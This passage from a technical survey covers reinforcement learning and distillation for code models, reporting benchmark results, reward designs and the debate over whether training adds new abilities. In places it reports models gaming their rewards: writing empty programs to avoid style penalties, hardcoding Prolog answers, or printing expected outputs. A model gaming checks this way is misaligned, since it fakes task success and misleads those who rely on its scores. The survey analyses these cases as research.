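| OpenHands SDK | 64.0 | 70.4 |
| Claude Code | 62.4 | 68.2 |
| OpenCode | 57.2 | 66.6 |

These gains on SWE-bench Verified are smaller than the 2025 gains, but the starting model was far better. Harnesses often shorten or rewrite the conversation between steps, so training on the final transcript may update the policy on text it didn't generate. The team avoided this by recording the tokens as the policy generated them.

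Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), who work at the training-data supplier Surge AI, report the broadest gains in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They used GSPO and 64 H200 GPUs to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. They updated only a small set of added parameters and used fewer than 14,000 rollouts, compared with SWE-RL's 819,000.

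Their reward is the share of requested checks that the agent's work passes, but it drops to zero if the agent breaks any existing test. An agent that passes 3 of 12 checks gets 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests gets 0, so the policy can't increase its reward by breaking old features to add new ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
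| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

(The DeepSWE benchmark, which asks for new features in existing projects, has nothing to do with the agent DeepSWE-Preview.)

Before training, the model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. When most failed attempts are nearly complete, partial credit moves the policy toward a full solution, unlike in the largest-sum task, where it rewarded a shortcut that did not lead to one.

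Some of the individual gains are uncertain. Each trained score comes from one run, and the SWE-Marathon gain is an increase from one solved task to five. The Terminal-Bench 3 score excludes eight runs that failed for technical reasons, and would be 10.8% if they counted as failures. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is not statistically significant on its own, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's public tasks are broken, according to *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026). Taken together, though, the improvements are very unlikely to be due to chance, and they include gains on two harnesses that the model had never used in training.

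Mehta and colleagues attribute the gains to better working habits, such as checking every requirement and testing against the specification instead of the code just written. They identified these habits by reading attempts at tasks that the trained model had newly solved, where improvements would be expected. They also did not compare their reward with a pass/fail reward, or their tasks with cheaper, automatically collected ones. The result shows that a small, careful dataset can improve a strong agent, but it does not establish that the experts' work or the reward formula caused the improvement.

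## What small models gain and where they stop

Few teams can train or even run a model as large as Kimi K2.7 Code. A model of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters fits on a single machine, and three methods can improve its coding: reinforcement learning alone, distillation from a stronger model, or distillation followed by reinforcement learning.

### Two routes from one 32B model

*DeepSeek-R1* reports the best-known comparison, between two copies of the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. The other got only supervised fine-tuning, on the 800,000 examples collected while building R1.

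| Model | LiveCodeBench (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | 40.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | 57.2 | 72.6 |
| R1 itself | 65.9 | 79.8 |

Distillation scored 17 points higher than reinforcement learning on code and nearly 26 points higher on mathematics. It also needed less data, since the reinforcement learning run produced over five million answers at 512 rollouts per step. That run was competitive for its time, roughly matching QwQ-32B-Preview, Qwen's reasoning model of late 2024, which scored 41.9% on LiveCodeBench. DAPO's later fixes brought the same pretrained model to 50% on AIME 2024, which closes little of the gap with distillation.

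The distilled model benefits from reinforcement learning done on a model twenty times its size. Distillation would be the more expensive option for anyone who had to train that teacher first. But R1 is free to download, so it still makes sense for most teams to start by distilling an open model if one already does the task well. DeepSeek adds that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

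The size of the student matters a great deal up to a point. These are DeepSeek's distilled models, all trained on the same examples:

| Student | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 7B | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama 8B | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen 14B | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen 32B | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama 70B | 57.5 | 1633 |

The two smallest students started from Qwen models specialised in mathematics, which probably held back their coding scores.

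Reinforcement learning without a teacher gave DeepSeek mixed results on small models. Early runs on a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek concluded that the method depends heavily on model capacity. But in another DeepSeek experiment, Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. Qwen2-Math-7B is no bigger than the 7B model that failed, so what it had learned in pretraining must matter too. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) lists many other groups that tried direct reinforcement learning on models smaller than 32B after R1 and made noticeable progress.

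### A teacher that grades the student's own work

In ordinary distillation, the student trains only on text that the teacher wrote. Once it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it is in a situation that none of its examples covered. This problem gets worse with long answers.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a remedy. The student writes a rollout, as in reinforcement learning. The teacher then reads it and computes how probable it would have found each token. Each token gets its own advantage,

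Aₜ = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is log(0.05/0.5), or −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.18. This method gives feedback on every token, even when the answer is unfinished, while a test suite gives one result for a whole program.

In one example, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher mainly penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. It gave the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

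The Qwen team's figures, which Thinking Machines reproduces, are for an 8B model that had already gone through ordinary distillation:

| Further training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Teacher grades the student's rollouts | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. Thinking Machines got a similar result in its own run, going from 60% to 70% on AIME in about 150 steps. Neither experiment measured coding performance, but the method has spread quickly. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers of this kind.

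Distillation takes little compute only if a good teacher already exists. *Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (2026) compared two ways of training a 1.7B agent for ScienceWorld, a text-based game of science experiments. Training a teacher with GRPO and then having it grade the student took 1,217 GPU-hours, about 1,170 of them for the teacher. Using an off-the-shelf teacher without further training, but with a more elaborate grading method, took 281 GPU-hours in total, and the student succeeded more often (46.2% against 38.7%). Teams that do train their own teacher can save some compute by reusing its rollouts. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) turns the correct ones into fine-tuning examples and pairs of right and wrong answers into preference data, so the teacher doesn't have to generate a new set.

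Having the student generate its rollouts once, before training starts, and grading them once also saves compute. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), 100 training steps for a 1.7B student took 5.0 GPU-hours this way and 56.8 with the usual method. Much of the difference comes from rollout length, because the stored rollouts were capped at 4,000 tokens and the usual ones at 16,000. With a 4,000-token cap, the usual method took 11.7 GPU-hours.

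The teacher's grades can mislead the student, because a strong teacher may prefer a step that leads to the solution only if the student can complete the remaining steps. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) points out that one common version of the method reinforces the teacher's choices whether or not they help the student succeed. The grades also become less reliable late in a long rollout, so *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) starts with short segments and lengthens them during training. Unlike the teacher, a verifier can check whether the program works, and LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes training software that combines the teacher's grades with a GRPO or PPO objective.

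The method can also be impractical because it needs the teacher's probability for every token of the student's text, which many commercial services don't provide. Ordinary distillation needs only the teacher's answers.

### Distillation, then reinforcement learning

DeepSeek fine-tuned its small models but did not apply reinforcement learning to them, though it expected that to improve them substantially. CodeReasoner's 7B model, for example, gained 16 points from reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

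Distilling a model before reinforcement learning does not always work, and it failed in a DeepSWE-Preview experiment that started from a model fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. Before starting reinforcement learning, it is worth sampling the distilled model several times on each training problem. If most problems give a mixture of passes and failures, GRPO has differences in reward to learn from.

### Models of about a billion parameters

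In *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B on MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. They compared three rewards (unit tests, penalties from the style checker Ruff, and both together) using both GRPO and GSPO.

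The best set-up used the combined reward and raised pass@1 by 13 points. With Ruff alone, the models tended to write shorter programs, which drew fewer warnings but didn't reliably work better. Yao and colleagues had found an extreme case, in which a model rewarded only for quality wrote empty programs. The 13-point gain is the best of several results, and the test exercises came from the same collection as the training data, so it is weak evidence about other coding tasks.

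In *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)*, Sijwali and Saha trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on harder problems from APPS+, a set of interview and contest tasks. The reward was pass/fail at first, then gave partial credit for valid syntax, running without a crash and printing something. They also used a static analyser to discourage unsafe shortcuts. On 100 test problems, 63% of the resulting programs had valid syntax, compared with 27% when training used partial credit from the start. Training with only the pass/fail reward left the model worse than it had been after supervised fine-tuning.

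Those gains are in writing valid Python. Only nine of the 100 programs passed even one test, and a program can pass one test by printing "0" when that happens to be the expected output. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a similar pilot on the same model, used the same lenient measure on 20 test problems and warns against treating its numbers as a benchmark.

Slightly larger models do better. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raised a 1.5B Qwen model from 13.3% to 26.1% on LiveCodeBench and a 3B one from 26.9% to 39.0%. Three rival curriculum methods brought the 1.5B model to between 23.9% and 24.8%, so most of its gain didn't depend on the paper's way of ordering the problems. The paper also reports higher scores on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval for several models, which should be impossible for the same set of programs, since HumanEval+ only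 adds tests. The LiveCodeBench gains are large enough to hold up despite some measurement error, but a difference of a point or two means little.

Another approach is to make the task smaller. In *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025), models as small as 1B parameters repair faulty Python programs. The model issues short commands to a text editor instead of reasoning freely, and sees the test results after running the code. This gives it fewer options at each step and more frequent feedback.

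### Prolog, with an interpreter in the loop

In Prolog, a logic programming language, the programmer states facts and rules, and the interpreter searches for values that satisfy a query. Public Prolog code is scarce, and small models write Prolog badly. In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct to answer school-level arithmetic word problems from GSM8K by writing Prolog. *The Interpreter as Teacher* is a shorter account of the same work.

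Suppose someone sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. A good answer is

```
clips(X) :- April is 48, May is April / 2, X is April + May.
```

The interpreter runs the query `clips(X)` and returns 72. The reward is +1 for the right result, −1 for a wrong one, −0.5 for a program that doesn't run and −0.1 for one that gives no result within five seconds. Correct formatting earns up to about 1.6 more.

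Plain GRPO made the 7B model worse when its prompt included a worked example. Its answers shrank to about 41 tokens on average, and accuracy fell. Pennino and colleagues call this *reasoning contraction*. They added a reward of 1 for reasoning of about 90 to 130 tokens, then also removed the KL penalty. The table gives pass@4 on GSM8K, with the trained models measured after 1,500 steps:

| 7B model | No example in the prompt (%) | One example (%) |
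|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.7 | 81.4 |
| GRPO | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| GRPO with length reward | 78.0 | 85.6 |
| The same without the KL penalty | 88.2 | 89.3 |

The team blames the KL penalty for tying the policy too closely to its starting point. The results in the second column are hard to reconcile with this explanation. The starting model wrote longer answers and scored 81.4%, so a penalty for moving away from it should have slowed the decline. In Lisp, another rare language, the same model improved from 57.2% to 87.0% with the penalty in place. The team also removed the penalty only when it added the length reward, and the length reward by itself more than made up for the loss.

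The reward scheme is at least as plausible an explanation. It scores a wrong answer lower than a program that times out. If six of eight equally well-formatted programs give wrong answers and two time out, the two that time out get an advantage of +1.73, the same advantage two correct programs would get among six failures under a pass/fail reward. GRPO's length bias, which favours short correct answers, may also have contributed.

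The results of plain GRPO on the smaller models depended heavily on size. Without an example in the prompt, the 3B model rose from 35% to 78%, while the 0.5B model stayed at zero. With one example, the 0.5B model reached 13%. On 20 general programming tasks from the Rosetta Code website, the 1.5B model went from solving none to four.

The interpreter checks only the result, so `clips(72).` earns the same reward as the program above. Pennino and colleagues found such hardcoded answers, mostly from the smaller models. A model can do the arithmetic in its written reasoning and then write a Prolog program that does little more than state the answer. A GSM8K score therefore partly measures arithmetic.

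### Why small models stop improving

The simplest limit is that a small model may solve too few problems to learn from. *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B solved 0.03% of the introductory problems in APPS+ at the first attempt. At that rate, 99.5% of 16-rollout groups would contain no correct solution, and 1,000 attempts would include a success only about a quarter of the time. The paper instead trained the model on human-written solutions, which guarantees some correct examples, but the best result was still only 1.94% on introductory problems and 0.16% on competition problems.

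Missing knowledge is harder to fix with a reward. Tang and colleagues describe a function that extends a list with a string. Python adds each character separately, but the untrained 7B model added the whole string as one item. A verifier can't reward a correct version that the model never writes, and a teacher that grades the student's rollouts has the same limitation. Supervised fine-tuning can introduce something new, which is why Thinking Machines generally does it first.

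Pennino and colleagues' own baselines are evidence against their stronger claim that scale cannot make up for missing training data. With no training on the task and no example in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 63.7% of the Prolog problems at 7B and 87.3% at 32B.

Long answers are a third difficulty. The code examples DeepSeek used for distillation averaged about 7,400 tokens, while CodeReasoner's limit during reinforcement learning was 4,096. A short limit saves memory and discourages rambling, but it rules out solutions that need more tokens. A higher limit helps only if the model can make good use of the extra tokens, and DeepSeek's early small models filled them with repetition. Repairing a real project is harder still, because the agent has to keep track of many files and the output of earlier commands.

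Training on a narrow task can also damage other skills, including closely related ones. CodeReasoner's training raised Llama 3 8B's average over eight execution measures from 39.4% to 51.6%, but its accuracy on one of them, stating a variable's value and type partway through a run, fell from 38.8% to 12.9%. The damage isn't inevitable, since the same training raised that score for the Qwen models, from 51.7% to 67.2% at 7B and from 60.0% to 79.9% at 14B. Tang and colleagues don't explain Llama's fall. It may have lost the ability to follow the question's format rather than the ability to track variables; they suspect a similar problem in SemCoder, an earlier model that gave no meaningful answers to that question. Either way, the higher average hides a loss that would matter to someone using the model for debugging.

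When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, the model also became worse at following instructions. Mixing in ordinary chat data reduces such losses. Chat data with answers written by the 8B model itself preserved its chat skills better than data with answers from a 32B model.

### When a small model beats a large one

When a small model is reported to match or beat a large one, usually only the small model was trained for the task. The large model's release date and the number of tasks tested matter as much as the large model's size.

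| Small model | Large model | Where it wins | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | GPT-4o, May 2024 version | AIME 2024: 28.9% against 9.3% | LiveCodeBench: 16.9% against 32.9% |
| CodeReasoner 7B | GPT-4o | Input and output prediction, four measures: 81.8% against 80.3% | REval, four measures: 72.3% against 77.3% |
| CodeReasoner 14B | GPT-4o | The same REval average: 81.1% against 77.3% | Naming the next line: 60.6% against 64.7% |
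| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B trained on Prolog | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GSM8K in Prolog, pass@4: 88.2% against 87.3% | Lead too small to be sure of |

DeepSeek's 1.5B model outperforms the best closed models on mathematics, a result DeepSeek calls remarkable, but not on LiveCodeBench. CodeReasoner's 7B model beats GPT-4o on the first average only because it is better at finding inputs. GPT-4o is better at predicting outputs on both benchmarks. The 14B result is more convincing, though GPT-4o was already an old model by 2026.

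The 7B model's lead over the 32B model in Prolog is about 12 of 1,319 problems, roughly what chance could produce. Pennino and colleagues report 89.3% for the 7B model with an example in its prompt, but the 32B model had none. One example had raised the untrained 7B model's score by 18 points, so it could well have helped the larger model too. The comparison in which CodeGemma, trained with RLSF, beat GPT-3.5 was also unequal, because GPT-3.5 had to guess the output format.

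### Fresh problems in many languages

General coding skill still depends on size, at least within one family of models. *Multi-LCB* (2026) extends LiveCodeBench, with its dated contest problems, to twelve programming languages:

| Model | Average (%) | Weakest language (%) | Strongest language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 20.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.4 | 31.5 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.6 | 35.6 | 57.6 |
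| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 48.9 | 33.6 | 58.9 |
| Devstral Small | 21.3 | 16.1 | 24.7 |

The 32B model matches Qwen3-235B, which is seven times its size, while the 8B model is 15 points behind. Size alone doesn't determine the score, since Devstral Small, a 24B model built for software agents, scores lower than the 8B Qwen. Qwen3-235B dates from 2025, and the best models are now well ahead of it, so matching it doesn't mean that a 32B model keeps up with them.

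In more recent comparisons, the size of the gap depends on the task. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B resolved up to 70.4% of SWE-bench Verified, about ten points below Claude Opus 4.6. On Dafny programs with proofs, Ma and colleagues' specialised 35B system reached 93.5%, compared with 97.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Neither benchmark consists of fresh problems, and the models in the first comparison ran with different surrounding software.

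### The case for a specialist

A small model can be the right choice without being the best at everything. According to Thinking Machines, a company can keep its code private by running a small model on its own machines, update the model more easily, and pay less for each answer. Training can also be cheap. Pennino and colleagues used a single GPU for most of their work. For private documents or an in-house library, a large model has no prior knowledge to draw on, because its pretraining never included them.

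Specialisation can also help a model that starts out very poor at a task. *RLPF* (2026) trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3-32B on writing fast programs. Before training, most of the model's programs failed before their speed could be measured, and the model scored 11.1% on the benchmark's measure of usable programs. Training raised that score to 54.6% on kinds of task that weren't in the training set. Much of the gain came from producing code that works at all.

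The strongest evidence comes from Form, a rare language for symbolic algebra that particle physicists use for very long calculations. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned an 8B model on 4,633 examples that the Form program had checked. On the larger benchmarks, the model clearly beat general models of up to 756 billion parameters. On two small sets of more open-ended tasks, one with 44 tasks and the other with 32, no model solved a quarter, and the differences between the leaders were too small to interpret. The paper used supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. It proposes reinforcement learning as a next step because the Form program can check each answer automatically.

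## New abilities or more reliable old ones

When reinforcement learning raises a model's score, the model may have learned to solve problems that were out of its reach before. It may also just solve familiar problems more often. A single accuracy figure can't separate the two. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves six of them in 90% of its attempts and the other four never. Pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, then looks like this:

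| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The trained model is over five times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, so it is the better choice when only one answer can be used. With nine or more attempts, the base model solves more problems.

Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether real models behave like this. If training only makes existing solutions more reliable, a team should choose a base model by what it can solve given many attempts, and get anything missing from a teacher model. If training can also produce new solutions, it may be worth continuing on problems the model seems unable to solve.

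### Crossing curves

Yue and colleagues found crossing pass@k curves in mathematics, code and questions about images. For code, they tested CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained from an instruction-tuned model for 832 steps on 12,000 contest problems, and DeepCoder-14B, then the strongest openly available coding model of its kind. Each trained model did better than its starting model with few attempts, but the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew.

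The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as before training. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the 7B starting model solved 23 and CodeR1-Zero solved 20. Both models solved 19 of these, so the trained model solved one new problem and failed four that the starting model had solved.

Yue and colleagues then measured how probable the base model finds the trained model's answers. They used *perplexity*, which for an answer of T tokens is

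exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(tokenₜ) ).

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means that it gave each token a probability of one half on average. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had perplexities under the base model at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers, so they looked like answers the base model would readily write.

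This evidence is weak because it covers only two problems and because an average over tokens can hide a single decisive step. If a 1,000-token answer contains one token that the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, that token raises the perplexity by about 1% but makes the whole answer 10,000 times less likely.

Distillation had a different effect from reinforcement learning. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model in mathematics at every number of attempts. Training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had apparently given it approaches that the base model lacked.

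Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, on 2,000 mathematics problems. They measured efficiency as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. This gap would be zero if the trained model could solve in one attempt every problem that the base model can solve in 256. The paper's text gives gaps of 42.6 to 43.9 points, while the scores in its table imply 41.0 to 45.3. Either way, all six algorithms left a gap of over 40 points, and the choice between them mattered little.

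The same table weakens the claim that the base model always wins in the end. On held-out problems from the training collection, three of the six algorithms finished level with the base model's pass@256 or slightly above it. On MATH500, all six finished slightly above. The loss became clear only as GRPO training went on:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, held-out problems (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
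| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by about three points and pass@256 fell by more than four.

### What the theory says

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, give a simple mathematical model of this kind of training. Let c be the probability that the base model answers a given problem correctly. Ideal training with a pass/fail reward and a KL penalty multiplies the weight of every correct answer by the same factor a, which is larger when the penalty is weaker. The new probability of a correct answer is

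c′ = ac / (1 − c + ac).

If a is 1,000 and the base model's success rate c is one in a thousand, c′ is about 0.5. If c is one in a billion, c′ is one in a million, which is still useless in practice. If c is zero, c′ is zero too. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (Ni, Tan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and concludes that GRPO sharpens what a model learned in pretraining and cannot find entirely new solutions.

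But the formula supports the sceptics less than it seems to. Language models normally give every possible token some probability, so c is tiny for a hard problem but never exactly zero. Also, c′ is never smaller than c, so ideal training cannot lower pass@k, and the crossing curves need another explanation.

Small samples are one reason reinforcement learning can make a model lose solutions it could previously find. When the policy rarely solves a problem, most groups of sampled answers contain no correct one, so it learns nothing from them. Updates on other problems still change the same parameters, and can make the policy lose the rare solution. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that a policy with a right and a wrong approach to a problem can settle on the wrong one because training uses so few samples. The paper therefore recommends sharpening the policy on easy problems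 and keeping its answers varied on problems it only sometimes solves.

Because the model's parameters are shared, training on one problem can also improve performance on others, which the formula leaves out because it treats each problem separately. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on solvable problems makes individual steps more reliable, which lets the model solve longer problems. Suppose a solution takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on other problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds in 35% of attempts. Making old skills more reliable can therefore let a model solve problems that were practically unsolvable before.

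### Models with known pretraining

Nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly what data went into pretraining most language models. Ni and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own 45-million-parameter transformers on short strings of characters. The models had to replace every character according to a fixed table, rotate the string by one place, or do several such operations in a row.

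Models pretrained on examples with one and two replacements scored 0% on examples with three, both before and after GRPO. When three-replacement examples made up between 2.5% and a third of the pretraining data, GRPO raised the score by 8 to 39 points. GRPO also didn't improve performance on characters that were missing from pretraining, even though the rule was the same. Models that had learned replacement and rotation separately scored 0% on the two combined, before and after GRPO.

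The one exception was some models that had seen only problems with two and three replacements in pretraining and could not solve problems with one. GRPO on one-replacement problems raised their score by 6 points, probably because a single replacement is part of the longer tasks. The models were very small and trained on only 1,000 GRPO examples, so the zeros are weak evidence about the effect of long training on a large model with many related skills.

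Ni and colleagues found uneven gains in ordinary language models too. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 31.2 points on MATH500 but by only 5.2 on PharmDB, a dataset about drugs. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 1.4 points on MATH500 and 16.7 on PharmDB. The researchers attribute this to differences in pretraining. But the Llama model was already instruction-tuned and the Qwen model was not, so some of Qwen's gain in mathematics may come from learning to present its answers properly.

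### ProRL: longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that RL can produce new abilities in *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They argued that base models catch up with RL-trained models mainly in fields that their earlier training covered well, and that long RL training on a wider range of tasks can expand what a model can solve. They trained a 1.5B model distilled from R1, using GRPO with a higher upper clip and dynamic sampling. They kept the KL penalty but periodically reset its reference model so the policy could keep moving away from its starting point.

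*The Invisible Leash*, by Wu and colleagues, tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Four of its eight authors had also worked on *ProRL*. ProRL's models had learned the expected answer format because their training included tasks from the puzzle collection Reasoning Gym, but the base model often wrote a fraction or a list in a form that the verifier rejected. The team corrected the formatting of such answers before scoring them.

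Even so, ProRL kept a lead on some puzzles. With one attempt per puzzle, it solved 88% of the graph-colouring puzzles with 20 vertices, while the base model solved none and needed 4,096 attempts to reach 90%. On *boxnet*, a puzzle about moving boxes, ProRL solved 49% with 16,384 attempts and the base model solved 35%. On other puzzles, the base model overtook ProRL as the number of attempts grew. On one about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%.

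Across all benchmarks, Wu and colleagues counted the questions that only the trained model solved (gained) and those that only its starting model solved (lost):

| Trained model | Gained, all questions | Lost | Gained, LiveCodeBench v5 | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, first version | 36 | 163 | 10 | 21 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 | 5 | 6 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 | 5 | 7 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 | not tested | not tested |
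| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 | not tested | not tested |

ProRL's second version gained 48 problems and lost 175. Even comparing a model with itself would produce some gains and losses, in roughly equal numbers, because a problem that it solves once in 2,048 attempts has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 2,048 more. The 7B models' results on LiveCodeBench fit that pattern, but 36 against 163 is far too lopsided to be chance.

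ProRL therefore supports a limited version of its makers' claim. Long training enabled the model to solve some puzzles that the base model almost never solved, but across all tasks the model lost more than it gained.

A model's answers can become less varied without a fall in token-level entropy, the usual warning sign during training. ProRL's average token-level entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, meaning its wording became more varied, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Teams therefore have to compare the final answers to detect a loss of variety.

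### Gains hidden by losses

Pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, if it stops solving a larger number of others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through GRPO-style training of a 7B mathematics model. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable, mostly early in training. The model stopped solving a larger number as training continued.

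They attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already sometimes solve. If a problem yields one success in eight rollouts, its success rate is probably around 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and it makes the model's answers more alike. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass over the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

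To test this explanation, the team updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight rollouts. GRPO produces no update from such groups, so they gave every failure a reward of −1 without comparing it with the group's average. This shifts probability from the wrong answers to other answers. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems that the model already solved lowered pass@256, and the drop was larger for problems with higher success rates.

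A method built on this idea matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on three benchmarks and raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of three problems. However, its pass@1 was somewhat lower than GRPO's, for example 9.9% against 10.8% on AIME 2025. Stopping training early is simpler and recovered much of the loss in pass@256. These results come from one 7B model trained on about 7,500 mathematics problems, but Yue and colleagues' figures at 150, 300 and 450 training steps follow the same pattern.

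### DELTA: from no successes to nearly all

The best evidence for a new ability comes from a puzzle that no model could have been trained on before. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents DELTA, a collection of programming tasks for testing what reinforcement learning can teach. One part is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the sequence of colours on their tapes. The team invented a small programming language for it, in which a program can only remove a colour from the front of the tape and branch on it, or add a colour to the end.

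In the HAS family, a program must accept only the tapes that contain a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO with a pass/fail reward did not improve the model, because every attempt in every group failed.

The team then trained in two phases. In the first, the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. It rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct. In the second, the reward was pass/fail. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the model ended up solving nearly 100% of unseen puzzles from the same family. The team calls this *grokking*, a term for sudden improvement after a long period without any.

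Zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3% on any one problem (at 95% confidence). If the team tested all 100 held-out puzzles this way and saw 12,800 failures, the average success rate could still be as high as about one in 4,300. The 450 flat training steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 48 problems at each step, produced about 346,000 rollouts. Even at a success rate of one in 10,000, about 35 of those would have been correct programs.

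Nobody can show that the starting model was completely unable to write a correct program, but that is too strict a test of whether training added a new ability. A model that succeeds once in many thousands of attempts can't do the task in any sense that matters to a user, and this model could do it after training.

A stronger objection is that partial credit supplied what the model lacked. It did add information by ranking programs that a pass/fail reward treats as equally bad, but that information came from running tests, not from a teacher that already knew the solution. The result therefore counts against the claim that reinforcement learning in general can't go beyond the base model. The narrower claim that pass/fail rewards teach nothing when every attempt fails still stands, and the team's failed run with plain GRPO supports it.

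The second phase even fits the sharpening formula. The warm-up raised the success rate from practically zero to a small value, which the pass/fail reward then multiplied. The training therefore sharpened an ability that the warmed-up model already had but that was new relative to the original model.

Training first on some related tasks could replace partial credit. Training on basic puzzles and then on a family about matching repeated patterns prepared the model for HAS, which is also about patterns. Another family of similar difficulty, in which colours stand for the digits of a number, did not prepare it. On PREPEND, a harder family, partial credit rose slightly and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

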